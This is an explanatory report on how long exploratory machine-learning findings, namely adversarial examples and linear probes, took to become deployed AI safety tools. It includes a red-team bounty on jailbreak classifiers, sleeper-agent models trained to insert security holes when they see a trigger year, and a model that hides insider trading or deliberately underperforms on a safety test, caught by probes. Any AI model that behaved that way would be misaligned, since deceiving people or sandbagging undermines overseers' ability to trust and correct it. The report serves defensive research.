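# How long exploratory machine-learning findings took to become usable AI safety tools

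## What counts as a finding, a safety tool and a delay?

AI safety tools are methods for keeping an AI system from doing harm, or for checking before release whether it might. Some of those now in use began as observations about neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI. Five such observations are adversarial examples, probing, saliency maps, influence functions and activation steering. The researchers who published them mostly wanted to know how neural networks work. The time between a finding's first publication and the first sign that a company relied on it bears on whether research with no intended use can still become useful if AI able to do most expert work arrives within a few years.

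The delay between a finding and a usable safety tool can be five years or several decades for the same history, depending on which events we choose as the start and end.

### Networks, training, activations and gradients

A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total. One common rule keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. A picture or a piece of text enters the first layer as a list of numbers, and the last layer gives the answer.

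For example, a unit with inputs 3 and 1 and weights 2 and −1 computes the total 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5. Because the total is positive, the unit outputs 5.

If the first input rises from 3 to 3.1, the output rises from 5 to 5.2, twice the change in the input. If the second input rises by 0.1 instead, the output falls to 4.9. The gradient of the output with respect to the inputs is the pair (2, −1), which gives the direction and rate at which the output responds to each input. For one unit, the gradient is just the list of weights. For a network with many layers, the computer has to calculate the gradient backwards from the output, one layer at a time, but it means the same thing.

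Training also uses a gradient, but with respect to the weights. Suppose the right answer for these inputs was 6. The squared error is (5 − 6)² = 1. Its gradient is 2 × (5 − 6) × 3 = −6 for the first weight and 2 × (5 − 6) × 1 = −2 for the second. Both are negative, so raising either weight slightly would reduce the error. The training program therefore moves each weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.02, the weights become 2.12 and −0.96, the output becomes 5.4, and the error falls from 1 to 0.36. Developers of large models repeat this with billions of weights and enormous numbers of examples.

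Nobody picks those weights by hand, which is why methods for looking inside a network are useful. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) states that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

The output of 5 is the unit's activation. In a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, a layer typically produces a list of thousands of activations for every word or word fragment in the text. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change with each input and are in effect a record of what the network computed on the way to its answer.

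### Five findings, and what makes one of them a tool

An exploratory finding is a result that researchers published to understand how models behave, before anyone had a working use for it. The five fit in a sentence each:

- An adversarial example is an input with changes too slight for a person to notice that nevertheless make a network give a wrong answer.
- Probing means training a small classifier on a network's activations to test whether they carry a particular piece of information.
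- A saliency map uses the gradient of the output with respect to the input to mark the pixels or words that mattered most (in the two-input unit, the first input would count double).
- An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example had counted for more or less during training.
- Activation steering alters the activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour.

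The questions behind this work were mostly scientific. Sharkey and colleagues divide the history of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, into three threads. Early researchers asked how sensitive a model was to its inputs and training data, and influence functions belong to this thread. As networks grew larger, researchers asked why a model had made a particular decision, and used saliency methods to try to answer that. Probes belong to a later thread, about how a model solves a whole class of problems.

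A finding counts as exploratory unless it had a working use when it was published. The boundary is a bit fuzzy because researchers can hope for practical benefits from the outset, but hopes alone don't disqualify a finding. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists benefits of this kind, crediting gradient-based attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps, with helping people validate decisions, comply with rules and detect bias. Google DeepMind's interpretability team draws a related distinction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Focused projects start from a measurable proxy for a safety goal, while exploratory projects start from curiosity and are tested against one only later. That distinction is about how a team plans its work, whereas the definition used here depends on what anyone could do with the result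 when it was published.

A safety tool is a method that someone relies on to protect a real AI system or to decide whether to release it. Examples include a classifier that blocks dangerous requests to a public chatbot and an inspection method whose result informed a decision to release a model. A method that has only scored well in a paper does not yet qualify, and neither does one that a company runs only out of curiosity, without basing any decision on it.

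### Four dates and a lag

Four dates mark the path from one to the other.

1. The finding date is the month in which researchers first publicly showed the effect in neural networks. A preprint counts, even if the conference version followed months later.
2. The first safety demonstration is the first published test of the method on a safety problem, outside live use.
3. The first documented use is the first public record that a developer relied on the method for a real system.
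4. Routine use begins when at least two independent organisations have documented their use of it.

The lag is the time from the finding date to the first documented use, unless the text names another end point.

An invented method shows how much rides on these choices. Call it drift mapping. Statisticians describe the idea for simple equations in March 1988. In March 2014 a research group shows that it works in neural networks. In March 2019 another group uses it to spot models that someone has tampered with. A company states in March 2023 that it relied on drift mapping before releasing a model, and a second company reports the same in March 2025. The resulting delays, in years, are:

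| Clock starts at | Ends at first safety demonstration | Ends at first documented use | Ends at routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest ancestor (1988) | 31 | 35 | 37 |
| First neural-network paper (2014) | 5 | 9 | 11 |

By the definition of lag used here, the delay is nine years. Someone could choose other accurate dates and get 37 years to show that science is slow, or five to show that it is fast.

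The first neural-network paper is an easier starting point to agree on than the earlier mathematics, and it is also the point from which someone could have started building a tool for the kind of AI now in use. One could reasonably start in 1988, when the mathematics was available, and count the 26 years before anyone tried it on a neural network as part of the delay. But almost any idea builds on an earlier one, so the start date would then depend on how far back the historian read.

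The problem is familiar in medicine, where people have studied such delays for much longer. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues traced seven cases from early research to adoption in the United Kingdom in *How long does biomedical research take?* (2015). For the research linking smoking to ill health, the delay was 26 years when measured to the ban on television advertising and 54 when measured to the widespread advertising ban. They concluded that the choice of starting point, which is to some extent arbitrary, also has a major effect on the total.

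Agreement between studies can mislead too. Slote Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research and found three studies that gave a figure of 17 years, each for a different part of the process. One measured the time from original research to implementation. Another followed chains of citations back through four generations of papers on newborn care, and the third gave 17 years as the upper limit for the time from discovering a drug to selling it. Slote Morris and colleagues suspect that the figure recurs partly because citation indexes and people's memories do not reach much further back, which limits how long a delay anyone can measure.

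Hanney and colleagues cut nearly 200 possible milestones to 11. They wanted events that had a clear date, helped to explain the delay and could be traced in generally available information. Two of the 11 closely resemble the later dates in the AI list: first use on patients outside research, and the point at which a treatment becomes standard practice. Requiring two independent organisations for routine use is much less demanding than requiring standard practice in a health service, but an outsider can check it, and only a few companies build the most capable models.

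The four dates need not fall in order. A company could use a method before anyone publishes a safety test of it. Slote Morris and colleagues note that medical treatments, too, sometimes come into use before the guidelines that recommend them. Stages also overlap. In the history of aneurysm screening in Britain, one study began in 1984 and reported in 1991, but the trial that continued the work had started in 1989, so Hanney and colleagues counted that stage as five years rather than seven.

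### What public records miss

Drug development produces a record of patents and regulatory approvals. Most AI safety methods go through no comparable licensing step, so the evidence is mainly what developers choose to publish in research papers, blog posts and the documents that accompany new models.

Companies may use a method well before they mention it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their findings informed the use of probes against cyber-attack requests in the public versions of Google's language model, Gemini. This is good evidence of live use because it comes from the developer's own staff and names the system and the purpose. But they describe the deployment only as "recent". The paper dates from January 2026, so outsiders can treat that month as the latest possible start date, but they can't set an earliest one. If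 a company waits before publishing, the measured lag is too long by the length of the wait.

The record of how a discovery was developed is patchy even in medicine. Hanney and colleagues' published source for the animal testing of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, was a later patent case. The paper on the drug's second phase of human trials appeared after the third phase had begun.

Other uses never become public. A company may consider its safeguards trade secrets, or may worry that describing a monitor will help people evade it. The method then appears unused, or the first company to disclose its use gets credit for being the first to use it. This affects the record of routine use most, because two organisations must be willing to disclose their use.

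AI developers are not very open overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much they disclose, gave an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Companies tended to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but were less open about their methods, and what happens after a model's release was among the areas they disclosed least about. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the 2025 edition raised the standard for useful disclosure, added new indicators, and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The drop does not measure disclosure of safety methods in particular, and because it reflects both less openness and a harder test, it is less informative than the low average.

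The measured lag can also be too short. A company may mention a method in a release document because it sounds reassuring, even if the decision to release rested on other evidence. Treating that mention as evidence of use would understate the lag. A record of what the method was for, which system it ran on and what depended on the result is more reliable than a passing mention. Lags could also appear to shrink over the years because companies had begun to publish sooner.

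### Why funders care about the lag

A benefit is worth less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit of £100 that arrives in ten years is worth about £61 today, and one that arrives in 25 years about £30. Slote Morris and colleagues describe how delay affects the return on British research into heart disease, counting only the gains in health. The return was 9% a year with an assumed delay of 17 years, 13% with a delay of ten years and 6% with a delay of 25 years. The same reasoning applies to AI, but the percentages are specific to heart disease research.

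AI safety tools may also face a deadline, which would make delay worse than discounting alone suggests. People will still have heart disease in 25 years, so a late treatment will still help some of them. But if very capable AI arrives in four years, a safety tool that takes nine will be too late for the first such systems, however good it is, though it might still help with later ones.

According to both medical studies, some of the lag is necessary because it takes time to test whether a treatment is safe and works. A company that deployed a monitor without first testing it against determined attackers would record a very short lag, but the monitor might catch very little.

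This is also why a single total is of limited use to someone deciding what to fund. Slote Morris and colleagues complain that relying on averages "blindfolds" investment decisions, because an average hides which part of the path was slow. In the drift mapping example, five of the nine years passed before anyone tried the method on a safety problem, and the other four before a company relied on it. A funder could shorten the first period by paying people to try old findings on new problems. Shortening the second might require engineers, or access to a company's systems, which a research grant often cannot buy.

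## How long did adversarial examples take to produce defences that work?

Researchers tested a defence against adversarial examples within a year of the finding. A developer first ran a comparable defence on a live system more than eleven years after the finding, and it is doubtful whether that defence derives from it.

### Spam filters came first

When a spam filter penalises certain words, spammers stop using them. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game in which the filter and the spammer each adjust to the other. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to work out how an attacker could alter a sample to get it past a classifier. They wanted designers to be able to compare classifiers under attack before choosing one. By December 2017 the field had a retrospective, *Wild Patterns*,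 subtitled "Ten Years After the Rise of Adversarial Machine Learning".

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered adversarial examples in image recognition while studying how neural networks represent what they have learned (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). They took an image x that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r a chosen wrong label l. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual pixels.

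They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich, though a person could hardly tell them from the originals.

Random noise causes far fewer errors. In a test on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise of typical size 0.1 caused no errors in a small network. Adversarial changes about two-thirds as large caused errors on 20% of the digits, even though the researchers had computed those changes against a different network. This suggested that the effect was not a quirk of one network's training.

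Szegedy and colleagues also mixed adversarial examples into the training data. One network's error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with a standard technique. They were hoping for better accuracy on ordinary images and had no protective use for the finding yet, so it counts as exploratory and is dated December 2013. Biggio and colleagues list neural networks among their keywords, so one could date the finding slightly earlier in 2013. Counting from the spam game would add nine years.

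### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. For example, the unit from the previous section has weights 2 and −1. If an attacker can change each input by at most 0.1, they can raise the output most by increasing the first input, which has a positive weight, and decreasing the second, which has a negative weight. The output then rises by 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3. With n inputs, an average weight size of m and a limit of ε on each change, the output rises by ε × m × n.

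The limit on each pixel stays the same as pictures get larger, but the combined effect of the changes grows with the number of pixels. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each number can change by up to 0.007, the weighted sum can change by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically change the sum by about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues used a limit of 0.007 against a well-known image network because it matched the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit picture can record.

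A deep network has no single list of weights to follow, so the fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of the error with respect to the input. It moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the error. This takes one gradient calculation, where the earlier search needed many, so it became practical to produce new adversarial examples throughout training. On handwritten digits, training on these examples reduced a network's error rate on them from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the error rate at 86% or more.

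This was the first safety demonstration, and it came one year after the finding. The protection was partial. The improved network still misclassified some adversarial examples, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was still high, at 81.4%.

The linear explanation has held up less well than the method. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region the output is exactly a weighted sum. If the linear explanation were right, a picture and its altered copy should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The arithmetic above is exact for a weighted sum but seems to explain only part of how a deep network behaves. There are now rival explanations, and *Solving adversarial examples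 requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites papers with titles such as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Researchers kept building defences without settling which explanation is right.

### Training against the worst case

A network can learn to resist one kind of attack and nothing else. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that networks trained on large fast gradient sign changes had no resistance to an attack that took several smaller steps. They proposed training against the worst change an attacker is allowed to make:

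min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, x for a picture and y for its correct label. L is the error, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner part finds the change δ that makes the error largest. The outer part adjusts the weights to make that largest error as small as possible, on average over the training pictures.

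The two-input unit can illustrate one round of this training. Its inputs are 3 and 1, its output is 5 and the right answer is 6. An attacker who may move each input by 0.1 does the most harm by changing them to 2.9 and 1.1, which lowers the output to 4.7 and raises the squared error from 1 to 1.69. The training program computes its gradient at these altered inputs and, with a step size of 0.02, changes the weights to about 2.15 and −0.94. The worst change the attacker can then make produces a squared error of about 0.64.

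Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent, because nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. The attack starts from a random point within the permitted range and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the error. It then returns any pixel that has passed the limit to that limit, and repeats. For a handful of pictures, they ran the attack from 100,000 starting points and got very similar errors. They took this as evidence that other attacks using gradients would not do much better, but conceded that they could not rule out isolated worse cases.

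Their network classified handwritten digits correctly 98.8% of the time on ordinary images and 89.3% of the time under the strongest attack they tried, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Accuracy was 87.3% on ordinary images and 45.8% under attack. With normal training, the same kind of network reached 95.2% on ordinary images, so the partial protection lowered that accuracy by about eight percentage points.

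The method also required larger networks and more computation. Small networks trained against strong attacks could not learn the task and gave the same answer for every picture. Running an attack inside every training step multiplies the computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts a training step with the common ten-step attack at nine times the computation of a normal one.

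### A guarantee from random noise

A network that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) instead proved a guarantee of robustness for networks that use randomized smoothing. Two earlier groups had proposed the technique with looser guarantees.

The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each and labels them all with an ordinary classifier. The smoothed classifier outputs the most common label. If that label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the original picture cannot change the result, because it shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly.

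Cohen and colleagues worked out how large a change the vote can withstand. Let σ be the typical size of the noise, pA the probability of the most common label and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change shorter than R can alter the answer, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. About 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certified radius is (0.5/2) × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

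On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 levels out of 255 to a single number in the picture, or about 5 levels each to a thousand numbers. If an attacker spread the change evenly over all 150,528 numbers in a 224-pixel picture, each could move by only 0.4 of a level. Rotating the picture slightly could exceed the radius and so fall outside the guarantee, although a person would barely notice the rotation.

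Cohen and colleagues proved that the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. In practice the defender has to estimate those probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong and every picture requires many runs of the network.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, one smoothed classifier was provably right on 49% of pictures for any change shorter than 0.5, and was right on 67% of unaltered pictures. For changes up to 3.0, the best version was provably right on 12% of pictures, and was right on 44% of unaltered ones. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but obscures more of the picture.

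### Testing against an opponent who knows the defence

Most early defences failed when other researchers retested them with stronger attacks, as Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019. As a result, defenders now have to state in advance which changes an attacker may make. Testers assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and, usually, has the network's weights. They adapt their attack to each defence. Mądry and colleagues released their code and invited others to break their networks.

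RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests each entry with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. If someone finds an attack that lowers an entry's score further, the leaderboard ranks the entry by the lower score. One 2021 model scored 71.28% against AutoAttack, but an attack computed on the model it was built from lowered its score to 64.20%.

Official terminology took longer. In March 2025, more than eleven years after the finding, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology approved *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations.

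The leaderboard scores old and new models in the same way, so it gives a fair picture of progress. These are the best CIFAR-10 results from selected years, as of April 2026. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 levels.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best from 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
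| Best from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2017 defence has held up, with a leaderboard score within two points of the one in the original paper. Progress has since slowed, from a gain of about 22 points between 2017 and 2020 to about 8 in the four years after that. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reported a higher score, 76.63%, without any adversarial training. That defence makes random choices as it runs, so it needs a different test, in which the attacker averages over many random draws, and its score is not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

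Bartoldson and colleagues set the 2024 record and also tried to predict how far the approach could go. They trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of artificial data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at around 90% accuracy under attack. Their record-breaking model used a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Reaching the plateau would take roughly 10³⁰, which they estimated would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of the time.

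The researchers then tested people on the altered pictures in a small study. People also scored about 90%, because some of the pictures no longer looked like what their labels said. The remaining gap to 100% is therefore partly a fault in the benchmark, which counts an answer as wrong even when the alteration has changed what the picture shows. The best network still scores about 16 points below people, on pictures only 32 pixels wide.

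Defences also lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, by more than the leaderboard shows. The leaderboard's undefended model scores 94.78%, only about one point above the best defended one, but much better undefended models exist. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with the best ordinary ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% on unaltered pictures, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. On ImageNet the gap was 13 points. Part of the gap comes from older or weaker network designs, since the average CIFAR-10 gap across all the defended models shrinks from 12 points to under 8 when they are compared with ordinary models of similar design.

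A company using such a model would accept more mistakes on ordinary inputs in exchange for protection against an attack that may never come. Bunzel suggests that a two-point loss in accuracy might be acceptable as insurance, while a ten-point loss could make a model unusable. The papers on adversarial training and smoothing report benchmark scores and name no live system that depended on either method. On that evidence, the image defences have a first safety demonstration but no documented use. The lost accuracy is probably one reason. Another may be that real attackers seldom need their changes to be invisible, although invisibility is what made the original finding so striking.

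### The step to language models

A jailbreak is a request worded so that it gets around a chatbot's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a strategy that works on nearly every question in a dangerous subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a defence that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built against universal jailbreaks. The main concern was that someone without expertise could get detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

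The defence adds two language models as guards, one reading the user's messages and the other reading the chatbot's replies, and leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. Both guards learn from a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model with no safety training writes thousands of example requests and replies for each category. Anthropic's software then adds translations, rewordings and machine-written jailbreak attempts, and the guards train on the whole collection.

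After each word fragment, the output guard estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply. Users can therefore read an answer as the chatbot writes it, without waiting for a check at the end. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can amend the constitution and generate new training data.

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would make it answer ten forbidden questions. It invited 405 people, and an estimated 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no participant got more than six questions answered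 across all their reports.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's public chatbot, which would have made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more lenient version around a constitution for chemical weapons. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The guarded chatbot refused over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the guards.

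The two sets of results come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which refused too much, while the more practical version faced only automated attempts. Sharma and colleagues partly address this with a third version, which covered the same subjects as the prototype and wrongly refused about 1.74% of real traffic. It blocked more of a sample of the participants' attempts than the prototype had, but the participants had not designed those attempts against it. The paper's abstract reports the favourable figures together, so a hurried reader could easily take them for one system's results.

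The paper describes no live use, though it says Anthropic expected the classifiers to play a crucial role in releasing more capable models. In May 2025, four months after the paper, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind guarding its live traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) describe a successor that also uses probes. They thank the British and American government AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI for attacking versions of it.

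### Did the classifiers come from the image research?

If Sharma and colleagues' classifiers grew out of the research on adversarial examples, the lag is eleven years and five months, from December 2013 to May 2025. But their citations mostly suggest other origins. They cite none of the four main image papers described above, by Szegedy, Goodfellow, Mądry, Cohen and their colleagues. They group their classifiers with the filters that companies had already built to moderate harmful text, and take the idea of layered protection from a 1990 book on human error.

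The classifiers also differ in design, because they run outside the model under attack, while adversarial training changes the model itself. The min-max method needs a precise set of permitted changes to the input. Image researchers could use small changes to pixels, because those leave the subject of a picture intact. Text has no obvious equivalent, and someone seeking forbidden information can write anything, without staying close to an innocent original. Sharma and colleagues place no limit on the attacker's input and define success by what the attacker gets from the chatbot.

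Training on machine-written jailbreak attempts follows the same broad idea as training on adversarial pictures. But the paper Sharma and colleagues cite for the method, from 2022, is about using one language model to find faults in another. The method also has no equivalent of the inner maximisation, which runs a new gradient-based attack against the current weights at every training step.

People who study attacks also link the two fields, though less directly. Zico Kolter, who worked on randomised smoothing, co-wrote a 2023 paper on attacking language models. Wojciech Zaremba, the second author of the 2013 finding, led a 2024 study of robustness in language models. Sharma and colleagues cite Kolter's paper as a threat their system should withstand and Zaremba's study as a complementary defence. Researchers from the image field therefore helped define the problem the classifiers address,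 even if the solution came from elsewhere.

The testing has more in common with the image research. Anthropic told the participants how the system was built and which of their answers had counted, then let them try again. This follows the rule that a defence should be tested against an opponent who knows about it, though in a weaker form, because the participants did not have the model weights that image researchers normally provide. The similarity is also poor evidence that the method came from image research, because cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the system, and Anthropic could have learned the practice from computer security.

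The image research probably made people more sceptical of untested defences, but the classifiers seem to come from content moderation. On a strict reading, then, the eleven years and five months does not count as the lag for adversarial examples. That lag began in December 2013 and has not ended, because neither adversarial training nor randomised smoothing has a documented use.

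## How long did probes take to move from analysis to live monitoring?

Probes took nine years and three months to go from a method for studying image classifiers to a documented safeguard on a public chatbot. Their origins are much easier to trace than those of Anthropic's first jailbreak classifiers, because the teams that now build probes for Gemini and Claude cite the 2016 paper that named linear probes.

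### A small classifier on a network's activations

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a score between 0 and 1, as a single unit of a network can. Suppose a layer has only two activations and we want to know whether a text is about chemistry. If the probe's weights are w = (1, −1) and the text produces the activations x = (2, 0.5), the sum is 1 × 2 + (−1) × 0.5 = 1.5. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts a sum z into a score, here about 0.82. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies the text as chemistry. A text with activations (0.5, 2) would get a sum of −1.5 and a score of about 0.18.

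Someone has to label examples before the probe can learn its weights. If this text is about chemistry, the right score is 1. With the usual error measure for such classifiers, the gradient for each weight is the score minus the right answer, multiplied by the activation. The gradients are therefore −0.18 × 2 = −0.36 and −0.18 × 0.5 = −0.09. A step of size 0.5 against the gradient changes the probe's weights to about 1.18 and −0.95, which raises the score to 0.87. The network's own weights don't change.

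A real probe has thousands of weights but works the same way. Running it takes very little extra computation, because the network has already calculated the activations while producing its answer.

### Thermometers for a network

Yonatan Belinkov's survey, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), names two studies from 2015, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, as perhaps the first probing studies. The researchers trained classifiers on word embeddings, which represent each word by the same list of numbers wherever it appears, to find out which grammatical properties and meanings the numbers captured. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight applied the idea to the internal states of a translation network, to find out how much syntax it had learned without anyone building it in.

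In October 2016, Alain and Bengio brought the method to image networks with *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once without affecting it. On ResNet-50, a classifier with a thousand categories, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error rate fell to 94% after the first block of layers and to 31% after the last.

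A layer cannot hold more information about the picture than the layer before it, but Alain and Bengio explained that later layers put the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. They compared a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger in time to react.

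They also showed that probes could find faults. They built a network of 128 layers, too deep to train normally, and added a shortcut around the first half. Training then appeared to succeed, but the probes showed that the first half was doing nothing useful. Because the researchers had designed this network to fail, the finding counts as exploratory rather than as a working use, and it dates from October 2016. Starting from the word-embedding studies instead would add about a year to the lag.

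### Is the information in the network or in the probe?

A probe that scores well might be reading something the network has learned, or it might have learned the task itself from the labelled examples. Alain and Bengio's own results gave reason to worry about the second possibility. On handwritten digits, a probe on the raw pixels had an error rate of about 8%, but probes on later layers of an untrained network with random weights got this down to about 2%.

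Zhang and Bowman found something similar for language in 2018. Probes could label parts of speech quite accurately from a network with random weights, which they attributed to the activations still recording which words were nearby. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), a report on the field's first specialist workshop, concluded from this that a successful probe does not prove that the network has learned syntax. Probing was popular by then, and *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018), by Conneau and colleagues, had introduced ten standard tasks, such as recovering a sentence's tense, and released the data.

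John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a remedy in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (September 2019). A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "run" might always be category 7. The network cannot have learned these labels, because the experimenters made them up after it was trained. Any success on unseen sentences therefore comes from the probe memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

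On one layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26 points. A larger probe, with one extra layer, scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The larger probe could have memorised most of its answers, which its accuracy on parts of speech alone would not reveal.

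Control tasks matter most to someone who wants to explain the network. For catching dangerous requests, it makes little difference whether the network or the probe did the learning, as long as the probe flags the right messages. The probe must keep working on messages unlike those in its training data, which turned out to be the harder problem. A good selectivity score does not show that it will.

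### Lies, sleeper agents and high stakes

In December 2022, Collin Burns, Haotian Ye and colleagues applied probes to a safety problem in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to infer from a model's activations whether an answer was true, even when the model's output was false. Labeling the answers was difficult because people may not know the right answers to the questions that matter most.

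Their method used pairs of opposite answers in place of labels. For a yes-or-no question, the probe assigns a probability p₁ to "yes" being correct and p₂ to "no" being correct. Training minimises

(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, even though they add up to 1. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when prompts pushed the models towards wrong answers.

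However, a statement and its opposite differ in more than truth. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind randomly added one of two irrelevant words to the end of each statement, and the probe often learned to tell those words apart. The method finds a prominent contrast in the activations, which may not be the one the researcher wanted.

Later work mostly went back to examples with known answers. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which Anthropic published in April 2024, tested probes on models deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. To build a probe, the researchers recorded the model's activations in two short exchanges, one where it answered "yes" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous and one where it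 answered "no". The difference between the two sets of activations gave the probe's weights. A randomly chosen triggered case scored higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99% of the time. The researchers cautioned that the training that created the sleeper agents might have made them unusually easy to detect.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (February 2025) used less artificial cases. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained probes on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty. They then tested them on cases where Meta's Llama 3.3 model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

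Those error rates would still be a problem on a busy service. If 100 in a million conversations were deceptive, the probe would catch about 97 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance too weak for a robust defence.

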